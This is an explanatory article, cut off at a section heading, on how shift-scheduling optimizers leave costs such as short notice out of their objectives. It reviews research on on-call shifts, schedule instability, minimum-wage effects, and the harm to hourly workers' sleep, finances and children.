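# Algorithmic Shift Scheduling and the Human Costs Its Objective Leaves Out

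## What does shift-scheduling software do, and what is it told to optimize?

Shift-scheduling software works out how many people a shop, restaurant or hospital ward needs each hour and draws up a roster of who works when. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau, 2025) traces the mathematical problem of shift scheduling to 1954. Retail and restaurant chains use the software to match wage spending to the number of customers. That goal encourages just-in-time scheduling, which means setting or changing workers' hours at short notice to follow demand. This reduces wage spending on slow days, but it also gives workers hours they cannot plan around, which researchers link to poor sleep and strained household budgets. Ten US jurisdictions now regulate the practice. How much these problems affect a schedule depends on what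 the software's designers and buyers have set it to minimize.

### From forecast to schedule

Scheduling starts with a forecast. Software from Workday, a business-software company, uses machine learning to estimate future sales, foot traffic and transactions from past records, according to its *Concept* page on labor demand forecasting. A manager can scale the estimate up or down for a season or a local event, then press a button to turn it into a staffing plan.

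That button applies a rule that converts demand into a number of staff. *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services* (Manik and Raber, 2026) describes three common rules. A productivity standard makes staff proportional to demand, such as one cashier for every twenty customers an hour. A service standard sets the number of staff needed to serve a fixed share of demand. An economic standard assigns a cost to each worker and a reward to each customer served, then sets the number of staff that maximizes total reward minus total cost. Manik and Raber note that planners usually do this conversion without any information about the available workforce, so they set the target before considering any particular worker.

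Next, the software builds shifts that meet the target and that people can work. If a store needs two cashiers at 11:00, five at 12:30 and two again at 14:00, short, staggered shifts fit best because the need doesn't divide into eight-hour days. Workday's engine sets each shift's start and end and assigns a qualified worker to it in the same calculation. Workday advertises shift increments as fine as 15 minutes. The manager reviews the draft, makes any necessary changes and publishes it.

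Scheduling software can also change the roster on the day itself. *Real-time planning*, a guide from Timefold, another scheduling vendor, describes a restaurant with four waiters on the evening roster. One calls in sick, and the software gives the shift to a colleague who had the night off. In a second version, nobody is ill but a large party books late, so the software adds two shifts and fills them. *Call to Duty*, a study of a US restaurant chain, distinguishes such same-day changes from short-notice schedules, which servers there mostly received two days ahead.

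### The problem in symbols

Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026), in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, give a compact objective for staffing an intensive-care unit: a staffing cost, a cost for each nurse too few and a cost for each nurse too many, summed over the hours of the plan. For a shop, with $i$ standing for a worker and $t$ for a time slot, the same idea becomes

$$\min_{a}\ \sum_{t}\left(w\,s_t + c_u\,u_t + c_o\,o_t\right)$$

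subject to

$$s_t=\sum_i a_{i,t},\qquad s_t+u_t-o_t=D_t,\qquad a_{i,t}\le A_{i,t},\qquad \sum_t a_{i,t}\le H_i,$$

with $u_t$ and $o_t$ never negative.

The software chooses $a_{i,t}$, which is 1 if worker $i$ is on shift in slot $t$ and 0 if not. The sum over all workers is $s_t$, the number at work, and $D_t$ is the forecast number needed. Understaffing, $u_t$, is the amount by which $s_t$ falls below $D_t$, and overstaffing, $o_t$, is the amount by which it exceeds $D_t$. The employer supplies the wage $w$ for one slot, the loss $c_u$ it assigns to each missing worker, and an extra charge $c_o$ for each surplus worker. $A_{i,t}$ is 1 when the worker is available and 0 otherwise, which keeps people out of slots they have ruled out. $H_i$ is the legal or contractual limit on that person's hours. Real models add further limits, such as a minimum rest between shifts.

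The sum on the first line is the **objective**, the quantity the optimizer minimizes (or, in other problems, maximizes). Availability and the ceiling on hours are **constraints**, which every acceptable schedule must meet even if that makes the objective worse. Understaffing carries a **penalty**, an amount added to the objective for an outcome that is unwanted but still allowed. *ASTOR* (2026), a paper on generating such models automatically, gives an example in which a nurse asks to work on Thursday and the solver drops the request, because granting it would add eight working hours and remove only one point of penalty.

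Suppose the objective counts $15 in wages for each hour worked, $40 for each hour of understaffing and $5 for each hour of overstaffing. If an hour needs four people and has three, adding a fourth costs $15 in wages but removes the $40 understaffing cost, so the total falls by $25. If the hour needs only three, adding a fourth costs $15 in wages and $5 for overstaffing, so the total rises by $20. The best schedule therefore matches staffing to demand as closely as the constraints permit.

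The formula does not account for when a worker learns of a shift. Two schedules with identical hours score the same even if one was posted three weeks ahead and the other the night before. Notice is a **missing term**, meaning a harm or benefit that people care about but that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. The nursing model of Yang and colleagues has the same gap. It includes an advance-notice requirement, set at two hours in the experiments, but only as a delay before extra nurses can start work. It has no penalty for the effect of such short notice on a nurse's day.

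A model for a real shop is longer but has the same structure. Gusmeroli and Bettinelli (2024), in *A Mixed-integer Linear Program to create the shifts in a supermarket*, built one for a large Italian retail company and tested it on three weeks at a store with 66 employees, using 15-minute slots. The model's legal constraints limit daily and total hours, consecutive working days, unbroken working time and the span from the first to the last slot of the day, and they require a minimum rest between working days. The objective adds uncovered demand, weighted by task priority, to a penalty for giving people tasks that suit them less. It does not include wages. The company asked for maximum coverage, in part to spare employees overwork.

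The managers' own schedules for those weeks left between 356 and 374 hours of demand uncovered and broke between 544 and 744 rules a week. The model's schedules left between 59 and 110 hours uncovered and broke no rules, and they took an hour of computing compared with roughly six hours of a manager's time. The count of broken rules combines labor-law limits with the company's house rules, so we can't tell from it how many of the violations hurt anyone. Still, the software has the advantage of following every rule it is given, which managers under pressure do not do. But the model does not account for how early employees find out their hours.

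### What commercial products count

Vendors publish less mathematics than researchers do, but their manuals list the constraints and goals. Workday's *Concept* page on its optimization engine lists fixed constraints that include time off, minimum rest between shifts, meal rules, and the shortest and longest permitted shifts. It also lists nine softer goals, each with a weight from 0 to 100. Workday also ranks these goals by built-in importance. Keeping the roster similar from week to week comes first, followed by the maximum and minimum for a person's weekly hours, a cap on days worked, and covering forecast demand. Labor cost is sixth. The last three goals are meeting workers' preferences for how many hours they work, which roles they do, and which days and times they work, in that order.

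Ranking consistency first helps anyone who needs the same hours each week, but a worker's own requests count for less than the wage bill. The employer can change these defaults. Workday's *Set Up the Optimization Engine* tells administrators that a weight of zero removes a goal from consideration, and gives the example of weighting labor cost above every other objective. Neither the constraints nor the goals include days of notice, on-call shifts or cancellations. An employer can still give good notice by publishing schedules early, but the employer makes that decision outside the optimization.

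Other products follow a similar pattern. Infor's *Preferences* page lets the employer set penalties from 0 to 9 for over- and understaffing, and has a setting that favors the lower-paid employee when all else is equal. It also offers optional fairness rules, including a cap on each person's closing shifts. Oracle's *Fairness Rules and Coverage Priority for Schedule Generation* describes a rule that shares on-call shifts more evenly across a team. The rule has lower priority than coverage and does not reduce the total amount of on-call work.

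Scheduling software can take workers' wishes into account. An article from INFORMS (2004), the operations-research society, described a retail objective that combined payroll cost with penalties for breaking rules or going against employee preferences. *Retail store scheduling for profit* (Chapados, Joliveau and colleagues, 2014) described the usual retail method more narrowly, as minimizing payroll by fitting staff closely to a curve drawn from sales forecasts. Both descriptions are compatible with software that gives preferences some weight, but seldom enough to change the schedule.

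### Where a human cost can go

A scheduling model can include a burden on workers in its objective, include it in its constraints, or leave it out, and modelers treat the same burden differently. For example, *Enhancing Genetic Algorithms with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) puts requests for days off in the objective, where ignoring one adds a penalty alongside those for under- and overstaffing. *Robust personnel rostering* (Doneda, Smet and colleagues, 2024) lists requests not to work a given shift among the constraints.

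Workday also lets the employer change the limit on weekly hours from a constraint to a weighted goal. When a schedule leaves too much demand uncovered, Workday's *Troubleshooting* page suggests making this change, setting the weight low, and lowering consistency.

Workday's lists don't include late changes, but scheduling software can penalize them. Timefold's guide includes an optional disruption rule that adds a penalty whenever replanning takes a published shift away from the employee who had it. The employer can multiply the penalty by up to five for shifts that start soon. Because the mathematics can handle late changes, leaving them out of an objective is a choice by vendors and buyers.

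Leaving something out of the objective can lead to externalities and side effects. An **externality** is a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Reserve shifts, in which an employee stays on call to cover for absent colleagues, can create one. Doneda and colleagues observe that these shifts usually cost an organization far less than regular shifts or overtime, but that their unpredictability harms employees whether or not they are called in. Their model counts the on-call wage for each reserve shift as a cost and caps the number of these shifts per nurse, but the nurse bears any harm beyond what the wage covers. A **side effect** is a change an optimizer causes that its task did not require and its objective does not count. For example, a cashier might drop an evening class because her Tuesday shifts keep changing.

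An externality and a missing term often coincide, but not always. If workers quit over their hours, the employer pays to recruit replacements. When a scheduler leaves out that expense, it is a missing term but not an externality, because the employer is also the decision-maker.

### How common unstable schedules are

*How Well is Fair Workweek Working* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports how many US service workers experience five practices that make their hours hard to predict. It uses Shift Project data, gathered between 2023 and 2025, on workers in food service, retail, logistics and hospitality.

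| Practice | Meaning | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed shift time | The employer moves the hours of a scheduled shift | 63% |
| Short notice | The schedule regularly arrives less than two weeks ahead | 59% |
| Clopening | A closing shift, then an opening shift the next morning, with little time to rest | 42% |
| On-call shift | The worker must stay available without knowing whether there will be work | 26% |
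| Canceled shift | The employer calls off a whole shift | 15% |

The on-call figure refers to the month before the survey. Nearly nine in ten workers had experienced at least one of the five practices. These numbers do not measure how much of the instability comes from software, since a manager using a paper rota can also cancel a shift.

The software became a public issue in August 2014, when the New York Times published *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (Kantor, 2014), a report on Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old Starbucks barista and single mother in San Diego. Navarro earned $9 an hour and rarely knew her schedule more than three days before the week began. She had put her degree on hold because she could not commit to classes, and she feared that asking for steadier hours would get her fewer. Within days, Starbucks promised to post hours a week ahead and make its scheduling software more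 flexible (Marketplace, *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*, 2014). A company spokesman, quoted by Nation's Restaurant News, said the software drafted schedules from employees' availability and preferences and that managers could change the draft.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil criticized such systems in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. According to InfoQ's review, she objects to the choice of efficiency and profitability as their objectives. The Starbucks reply does not fully answer that objection, because software can take in every employee's availability and preferences without penalizing a schedule that arrives only three days ahead. Berg and Johnston (2025) make a broader version of O'Neil's criticism in *AI in human resource management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization. They find that AI systems used for hiring, pay, scheduling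 and performance review often pursue reductive or poorly aligned objectives.

Researchers rely mainly on two designs to learn what unstable schedules do to people and whether laws against them work, because stories and prevalence figures cannot establish either. In a randomized experiment, they randomly assign a new practice to some stores or workers. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, so a later gap larger than chance would produce suggests that the practice caused it. Lawmakers do not choose cities at random, and most studies of scheduling laws, Schneider and Harknett note, instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the law covers with the change in a similar group it does not cover. If the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 15 percentage points in a covered city and by 5 in comparable cities without a law, the estimated effect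 would be 10 points. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

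## How does the risk of a slow day pass from the employer to the workers?

When a shop needs fewer people than it planned for, the employer can keep everyone on and pay for idle time, or it can cut hours, which takes away pay the workers were counting on. Hourly work usually leaves that choice to the employer, who pays only for hours worked. According to Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*, just-in-time scheduling helps firms cope with uncertain demand and absent staff, so they get by on fewer paid hours.

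According to Moneywise's *An NYC mom saw her steady full-time job turn into gig work*, researchers at Harvard's Shift Project say that having too many or too few staff used to be an ordinary risk of running a business, and that software that covers the hours at the lowest cost helps employers pass this risk to workers. The idea is older than most of the software now in use. *Passing the buck*, a 2008 article by Susan Lambert of the University of Chicago, refers in its subtitle to "labor flexibility practices that transfer risk onto hourly workers." The article is cited in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, a study of Los Angeles.

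### Two workers on call

Suppose a shift is equally likely to need four workers or six. Each worker costs the employer $90, and each worker missing from a busy shift costs it $150 in lost profit. The employer has to post the schedule before it knows how many workers it will need. Staying available costs an on-call worker $40 whether or not the call comes, perhaps because she has booked a babysitter or turned down other work. The employer pays on-call workers only if it calls them in.

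| Plan | Employer's cost, quiet shift | Employer's cost, busy shift | Employer's average cost | Workers' cost of staying available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 scheduled | $360 | $660 | $510 | $0 |
| 5 scheduled | $450 | $600 | $525 | $0 |
| 6 scheduled | $540 | $540 | $540 | $0 |
| 4 scheduled, 2 on call | $360 | $540 | $450 | $80 |
| 6 on call | $360 | $540 | $450 | $240 |

With a fixed schedule, the employer does best with four workers. A fifth would add $90 in wages and save $150 only half the time, or $75 on average. The employer therefore accepts being two people short whenever the shift is busy.

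Putting two more people on call removes that shortage without adding wages on quiet shifts. The employer's average cost falls from $510 to $450, a saving of $60, while the two on-call workers lose $80 between them. The employer and the workers together are $20 worse off, yet the employer still has a reason to do it.

On-call scheduling also moves uncertainty from the employer to the workers. Under the fixed schedule, the employer's cost varies by $300 between a quiet shift and a busy one, and the four workers' pay is certain. With two people on call, the employer's cost varies by only $180, and each of them earns either $90 or nothing.

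The last row of the table shows the effect of leaving the $40 out of the objective. Scheduling nobody and putting all six people on call also costs the employer $450, because the employer calls in four of them on a quiet shift and all six on a busy one. The workers' cost triples to $240, but a program that minimizes only wages and lost profit scores the two plans equally.

An employer can reach the same $450 without formal on-call shifts. It rosters six people and cancels two of their shifts if the day looks quiet. Those two workers may be worse off than if they had been on call, since they had reason to expect the pay.

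### When would wages cover the risk?

The $80 loss depends on the assumption that $90 in wages exactly compensates a worker for the hours worked. Working a shift then leaves her no better off than not working, so being called in brings no gain to offset the $40.

However, many hourly workers want more hours than they get. If a worked shift left a worker $30 better off, each on-call worker would gain $15 on average, because half the shifts are busy. The pair would then lose $50 instead of $80, which is less than the employer saves. If the benefit were $80 per worked shift, the pair would break even. The example therefore shows only that an employer can profit from an arrangement that costs workers more than it saves the employer. How often this happens depends on what the hours are worth to workers.

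Competition for staff could also push the cost back onto the employer. If nobody would go on call for less than $40, the on-call plan would cost $530 ($450 plus $80), and the employer would go back to scheduling four workers for $510.

Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, builds a model around this kind of pressure. The employer plans a worker's hours in advance and sets the actual hours once it sees how busy the day is. The worker dislikes any departure from the plan, in either direction, and large departures much more than small ones. The employer has to pay her enough to stay despite them. Its most profitable change to her hours is

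$$h_2-h_e=\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{2(\gamma+pb)}$$

where $h_e$ is the planned hours and $h_2$ the hours actually worked. The surprise in demand is $\varepsilon$, which is negative on a slow day. The price of what the business sells is $p$, the strength of the worker's dislike is $\gamma$, and $b$ measures how quickly extra hours lose their value to the business. If $p$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is −4, the employer cuts two hours from a worker who doesn't mind changes ($\gamma=0$) and one hour from a worker with $\gamma=1$.

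In this model, a worker's dislike of unpredictable hours restrains the employer only because it raises the wage needed to keep her. A minimum wage above that level weakens the restraint, because the employer can change her hours more before she would rather leave. Farkas therefore predicts that after a minimum-wage increase, employers will make schedules less predictable and adjust them more sharply to slow days. The effect should be larger where jobs are scarce, because workers there will put up with more.

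### What payroll records show

Farkas tested these predictions with records from Homebase, a company that sells scheduling, timekeeping and payroll tools to small businesses. The records cover nearly 1 million employees at about 34,500 restaurants, cafes and shops between 2016 and 2022. Farkas kept only businesses with 5 to 50 staff. Most payroll data contain only the hours people worked, but Homebase also stores the hours each person was scheduled to work as of one day before the shift, so Farkas could measure last-minute changes by comparing the two.

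Food and drink workers were scheduled for an average of 25.5 hours a week and worked 23.1. In retail the figures were 27.6 and 24.7. Counting both added and cut hours, actual hours differed from the previous day's schedule by about 1.3 hours a day. (Farkas sometimes gives this as a weekly figure, but a weekly difference that small would not fit these averages.) People typically worked three or four days a week, and over a month those days fell on five or six different days of the week.

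Workers might learn to anticipate such changes if the changes follow a pattern. To test this, Farkas trained a machine-learning model to predict a worker's scheduled hours for the next day from two weeks of schedules, hours worked, wages and weather. Its typical error was 1.84 hours, more than a quarter of a normal working day. A worker may know things missing from the data, such as a manager's habits, but she is unlikely to have better records.

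Low pay and unpredictable hours tended to go together. The lowest-paid workers usually worked fewer hours than scheduled, while the highest-paid usually worked more. Weekly hours also varied more, relative to their average, for people in their first three months than for those who had stayed over a year. If employers paid extra for unpredictability, we might expect the people with the least stable hours to earn more. This comparison provides no evidence that wages make up for the instability, but it doesn't rule it out, because experience can bring a worker both a better wage and a better schedule.

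### What happens when it rains

Averages cannot show whether slow business caused the changes, so Farkas used the weather to test this. Bad weather keeps customers away, and neither the manager nor the staff control it. Farkas compared the same worker's hours on different days, adjusting for county, industry and month, with a dry day between 60 and 70°F as the baseline.

People worked fewer hours on very hot, cold or wet days, and their schedules became less reliable. On days between 90 and 100°F, the difference between scheduled and worked hours was 1.3% larger than on baseline days. It was 10–15% larger below 30°F, 4–5% larger in light rain and more than a third larger in the heaviest rain. Because these changes came after the previous day's schedule, workers had little time to find other work or cancel childcare.

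Most employers can make such cuts cheaply. By Farkas's count, only eight states and the District of Columbia require employers to pay people who report for a shift and aren't needed, and Oregon's rule covers only minors.

Bad weather could also disrupt schedules because employees stay home. Farkas looked separately at the tenth of locations with the steadiest weekly hours, where staffing presumably depends less on the number of customers. Weather disrupted schedules less at these locations, at nearly every temperature and level of rainfall. If absences explained the whole effect, it should have been about as large there as elsewhere. Employers therefore probably caused part of the disruption, although staff at the steadiest businesses may also find it easier to get to work.

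Farkas followed 14,147 people who moved between almost 5,000 businesses. Workers who left an unpredictable business for a predictable one soon had far fewer last-minute schedule changes, and those who moved the other way had more. Differences between businesses accounted for 42% of the variation in last-minute changes, and differences between workers accounted for a smaller but still substantial 34%.

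### What happens when the minimum wage rises

Eight states raised their minimum wage by more than $1 between 2017 and 2022 without a similar increase in the two years before. Farkas used a form of difference-in-differences to compare workers there with workers in states that had no such increase or had not had one yet. Average hourly pay rose by 25 to 30 cents, less than the legal increase because many workers already earned more than the old minimum. Weekly hours did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

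Schedules became less reliable. The daily difference between scheduled and worked hours grew by about six minutes, and the weekly shortfall in hours worked grew by 45 minutes. Since workers' actual hours stayed roughly the same, managers seem to have scheduled people for more time than before and then cut it back. Farkas also interprets this as a hedge against slow days.

Bad weather also had a stronger effect after an increase. Days of extreme heat or cold added a further 8 to 17 minutes to the difference between scheduled and worked hours, and days of heavy rain added about 5 minutes. The model predicts this sharper reaction to slow days because keeping an idle worker on now costs more.

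Week-to-week variation in hours grew far more. One week's hours became about 20% less similar to the next week's, and the standard deviation of weekly hours roughly doubled, rising by nearly four hours. That is a surprisingly large response to 30 cents an hour, especially since last-minute changes grew by less than a tenth, so its size needs checking in other data before anyone relies on it.

New and long-serving staff had similar increases. Weekly hours became more variable in counties with high unemployment than in those with low, as the model predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate at which people left their jobs also rose by about 5%, with no matching rise in hiring. Farkas included only businesses that operated both before and after the increase, so the results do not cover any that closed.

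### What the instability costs workers each week

Farkas estimated the dollar cost of these changes by valuing an hour of a worker's time at between 33% and 75% of the average wage, which was $9.87 in the affected states. Last-minute changes grew by about 5 minutes a day, or 17.5 minutes over a typical week of 3.4 working days. At those values, the extra uncertainty costs a worker between $0.98 and $2.22 a week. The minimum-wage increase added about $10 to weekly pay, so this cost offsets roughly 10–22% of the gain.

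A broader calculation gives a much larger cost. Farkas treats the four-hour rise in the standard deviation of weekly hours as if each worker had to keep four more hours free every week. The cost is then between $13.02 and $29.61, which turns the $10 raise into a net loss of $3 to $20.

The smaller estimate is easier to defend because it counts minutes by which an employer actually departed from a schedule. A worker whose weekly hours vary more doesn't necessarily set aside that much extra time. She may use a free afternoon well, or lose far more than four hours' worth if a short week makes her late with the rent. Farkas presents both figures as rough calculations, and only the smaller one supports a firm conclusion, which is that last-minute changes offset some of the raise but leave most of it.

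Yu, Mankad and Shunko had reported a similar pattern in 2023, in *Evidence of the Unintended Labor Scheduling Implications of the Minimum Wage*. They studied a single retail company and, according to Farkas, found that schedules became more volatile after one state raised its minimum wage. Farkas looked for the effect across thousands of businesses in several states, using data that also show same-day schedule changes.

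### How much of this is the software's doing?

The businesses in Farkas's study all use a scheduling tool, but they may not use an optimizer. The paper's sample screens show a manager at a fictional cafe creating three nine-to-five shifts by hand and assigning them to an employee.

Farkas's results therefore provide strong evidence about incentives but only weak evidence against algorithms. An employer who pays only for hours worked and can change them freely has the same reason to cut a slow shift whether a manager or a program makes the schedule. The study doesn't rule out an effect from the software, since an optimizer may find cuts that a busy manager would miss. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar stores with and without an optimizer, under the same pay rules and similar demand.

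News reports often blame the technology more directly. OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) links erratic hours to technology that employers use to minimize labor costs and maximize productivity. One worker in the report, Yves Valerus, is a Haitian Creole interpreter in New York. According to Moneywise, she had a stable full-time schedule until her employer, LanguageLine, adopted a program that forecasts demand and revises schedules during the working day. She would come back from lunch to find her afternoon shift gone, and her income from interpreting fell by 18% in a year.

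The software plausibly made those midday cancellations easier. But LanguageLine adopted it during a financial crunch, which gave the company a separate reason to cut hours, so the two causes cannot be separated in this case. Carlos Aramayo, the president of a hospitality workers' union, told the US Senate that such working conditions are "management decisions" and not an inevitable result of software.

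Managers also change much of what the software proposes. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics* cites a Harvard Business write-up of a study in which managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84% of 99 million shifts. The figure does not measure whether these changes helped workers. A manager might move a shift so a student can attend class, or shorten it to stay within the payroll budget.

Research on overriding automated schedules has often focused on the effects on the business. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), Kwon, working with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, examines how managers can raise a store's labor productivity by overriding a tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. The three also wrote about the subject in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2022). UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Optimizing work schedules*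 (2015) reports that gross profits at Belk, a retailer, rose 2% within a few months after people began overriding the automated schedule about half the time. That before-and-after figure has no comparison group, so the overrides may not have caused the increase.

Managers may want larger crews than an algorithm recommends. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers at Amazon's warehouses repeatedly overrode a new labor-management system, particularly when they thought it would leave their area with too few people. They were protecting their area's output, and in such a case workers keep their hours because the manager's interest happens to match theirs.

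Some overrides correct mistakes in the data. *The impact of input inaccuracy on leveraging AI tools*, a 2025 working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman, studies this problem using evidence from algorithmic labor scheduling. Indeavor, which sells software for managing such data, also blames bad inputs for the high override rate and lists outdated skills records and unrecorded absences among the common faults.

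A wrong input can harm workers even when the software follows every rule. For example, a cashier may no longer be able to work on Tuesdays while her record still lists her as available. The optimizer gives her a Tuesday shift, which satisfies its availability constraint. When she objects, the manager has to replace her at short notice. Both workers now have a late schedule change because of an outdated record, rather than a slow day or a badly chosen objective.

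### Decisions above the store manager

If managers' habits were the main cause of late schedules, telling managers to post earlier should help. Lambert, Julia Henly, Michael Schoeny and Meghan Jarpe tested this at a national women's clothing chain in a randomized experiment published in 2019. According to Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules*, the researchers assigned some stores to post four weeks of schedules at the start of each month, while the others went on posting one week at a time, a few days ahead. Managers in both groups could still change a schedule after posting it.

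The managers largely did what the researchers asked, and many came to like the new system. But surveys of employees before and after the change found no difference between the two groups in how predictable workers felt their schedules were. This is good evidence that posting schedules earlier did little on its own to make them feel more predictable to workers at this chain, although the surveys may have missed a small benefit.

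The researchers then interviewed managers to find out why. One reason was that managers posted each month's schedule only a few days before the month began, which gave workers weeks of notice for their last shifts but only days for their first. Managers also kept changing the schedules after posting them, so the shifts workers had learned about early often moved.

Many of those changes began at headquarters. Managers had to add staff when they learned late about a sale or a delivery. Headquarters did not always send payroll budgets on time, and it set aside no working hours for making schedules. One manager said that getting the whole month's payroll at once was the "number one factor" in giving advance notice. Another described typing "new hire" into the schedule, hoping to fill the job before the week arrived, and then reworking the shifts around the new person's availability.

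These explanations are less certain than the survey result because they come from what managers said afterward and the experiment did not vary what headquarters did. But managers at the Gap, which ran its own scheduling experiment, described the same problem. One manager had four days' notice of a visit from corporate leaders and had to add 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare the store.

The trial suggests that customers and the weather aren't the only sources of uncertainty in staffing. A shop's head office knows about a sale or a delivery before the store does. In the example above, suppose promotions cause the busy shifts, and head office tells the store about each promotion before the schedule goes out. The manager can then schedule six people for those shifts and four for the rest. The employer's average cost is $450, the same as with two people on call, and nobody has to give up $40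 to stay available.

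## What does an unstable schedule do to workers and their families?

The example assumed that staying available costs a worker $40. The real burden is harder to measure because much of it is poor sleep, strained families and hastily arranged childcare, which payroll records don't contain, so researchers have to ask workers. Their largest source is sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett's Shift Project, the same survey that shows how common on-call shifts and clopenings are.

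### Distress, sleep and happiness

In *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, Schneider and Harknett (2019) surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 of the largest US retail and food-service companies. Between June 2016 and October 2017, the workers answered online questions about their schedules, sleep and happiness, and about how often they had recently felt nervous, hopeless or overwhelmed. The researchers compared workers with and without each scheduling practice, adjusting for pay, weekly hours, time in the job, education and family situation.

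Canceled shifts had some of the strongest links to poor well-being. Of the workers who had lost a shift at less than a day's notice in the past month, 64% were in psychological distress, compared with 43% of other workers. They were also more likely to sleep poorly (82% compared with 72%) and to be unhappy (43% compared with 26%). "Distress" here is a broad category, not a diagnosis, and includes people who had the symptoms, on average, between "a little" and "some" of the time.

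On-call shifts and clopenings were similarly linked to all three outcomes. Workers who got their schedules less than a week ahead also did worse than those with at least two weeks' notice. But workers with one to two weeks' notice were no more distressed than those with more, which suggests that the first week of notice matters most for distress.

Many workers face several of these practices at once. Schneider and Harknett counted six: a variable schedule, less than two weeks' notice, a canceled shift, an on-call shift, a clopening, and no say over hours. Distress was about 30 percentage points more common among workers who faced five or six of these practices than among those who faced one or two. Only 15% of workers who faced five or six slept well, compared with 35% of those who faced few.

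The researchers also calculated that, if these links were entirely causal, ending on-call shifts would reduce distress by 15 points among the workers who have them. Raising the minimum wage from $7.25 to $11.25 would reduce it by 2 points among those who got a raise. The raise would reach more workers, but ending on-call shifts would still reduce distress more across the whole sample, by 3.8 points compared with 1 point or less.

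This comparison is a good reason to study hours as well as pay, but a weak guide to policy. It leaves out what each change would cost employers, and it depends on the assumption that workers who stop having on-call shifts would become like coworkers who never had them.

### Money, time and other people

An unstable schedule can hurt a worker by making her income irregular or by disrupting her time at home. Schneider and Harknett separated these two effects with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things an intermediate factor explains. Suppose distress is 20 points higher among workers with unstable schedules, but only 12 points higher when researchers compare workers whose finances are equally secure. Finances would then account for 8 of the 20 points, or 40%.

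In the survey, financial insecurity accounted for 42% of the link between unstable schedules and distress, and conflict between work and family accounted for 76%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated them separately and they overlap. For example, a canceled shift can leave a family short on rent and also start an argument about it. The results for sleep and happiness were similar.

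The large share for family conflict partly reflects how the survey measured it. Workers rated four statements, and three mention schedules directly, such as "My work schedule makes it hard to be there for my family." Someone with bad hours will agree with that almost by definition, so the exact split is doubtful. But unstable schedules were still linked to distress after the researchers accounted for money, so lost income is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

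Workers with unstable schedules may also have less support from friends and coworkers. Woods, Harknett and Schneider (2026), in *The Double Bind of Precarious Work*, used Shift Project answers from 37,615 workers about whom they could turn to for help. Of the workers with none of five unstable scheduling practices, 60% were sure that someone would lend them $200 or give them a place to live, compared with 41% of those with all five. The share who felt well supported by coworkers was 57% in the first group and 30% in the second.

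Woods and colleagues suggest that people with changing shifts have to cancel plans with friends and rarely work with the same coworkers. They may also ask relatives for loans or babysitting so often that the relatives stop helping. People with unstable schedules could then lose support just when they need it. Among workers with nobody to call for advice, distress was 30 percentage points more common for those with the least stable schedules than for those with the most stable, compared with a 12-point difference among workers with the most people to call.

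In the 2016–17 survey, 65% of workers had experienced at least one serious hardship in the past year, such as going hungry, missing a utility payment or putting off medical care. Half doubted that they could find $400 in an emergency. *Hard Times* (Schneider and Harknett, 2019), a study of 28,500 hourly retail and food-service workers, found more hardship among those with unpredictable hours. Variable hours mean variable pay, and a worker who must keep her week free for one employer will struggle to take a second job to make up the difference.

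### How large is the effect on sleep?

*Losing sleep over work scheduling* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) looked at sleep in more detail among about 16,000 workers at 144 companies. The workers rated their sleep from 1 (poor) to 4 (very good), and the average was 2.1. To give a sense of scale, the researchers compared unstable schedules with two well-known causes of bad sleep: having a young child and working nights.

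| Circumstance | Difference in sleep rating |
|---|---|
| No control over hours, compared with a lot | −0.26 |
| Clopening in the past month | −0.19 |
| Changed shift time in the past month | −0.19 |
| Child under five | −0.19 |
| Less than one week's notice, compared with four or more | −0.14 |
| On-call shift in the past month | −0.12 |
| Regular night shift | −0.10 |

A clopening or a changed shift was associated with about as large a drop in sleep quality as having a child under five. Workers with unstable schedules also had more trouble falling asleep, woke more often and felt more tired in the morning.

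The comparison with night work is less convincing. Harknett and colleagues compared night workers with everyone else in the sample, and 60% of the sample had variable or rotating schedules. Many people in the comparison group therefore slept badly too, which makes night work look milder than it is. In the earlier survey, Schneider and Harknett compared different types of schedule with regular day shifts and found that night shifts had the strongest link to poor sleep.

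### Children

Late schedule changes also affect workers' families. *Who Cares if Parents Have Unpredictable Work Schedules* covers 3,653 retail and food-service workers with children under ten, who took the Shift Project survey in 2017 and 2018. Nearly 28% said their employer had asked them to work on call, and almost 70% had a last-minute schedule change in the past month, according to Policies for Action's *Why Making Parents' Work Schedules More Predictable Could Benefit Kids*.

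Parents in either situation used more childcare arrangements and relied more on informal care, including older siblings. They were also more likely to leave young children without an adult. This is probably because a parent who learns at noon about a four o'clock shift has to leave the children with whoever is free.

*Parental Exposure to Routine Work Schedule Uncertainty and Child Behavior*, a study of 4,275 parents whose children were 7.7 years old on average, links unpredictable schedules to more behavior problems in children, both outward, such as aggression, and inward, such as anxiety. Its analysis suggests that the link runs through less secure finances, less time together and parents' poorer well-being. *Parental Exposure to Work Schedule Instability and Child Sleep Quality* reports large associations between parents' unstable schedules and how long and how regularly their children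 sleep.

These studies rely on parents to describe their children. An exhausted parent may notice more bad behavior, or have less patience with it, so some of the link could come from how she sees the child.

### Do the schedules cause the harm?

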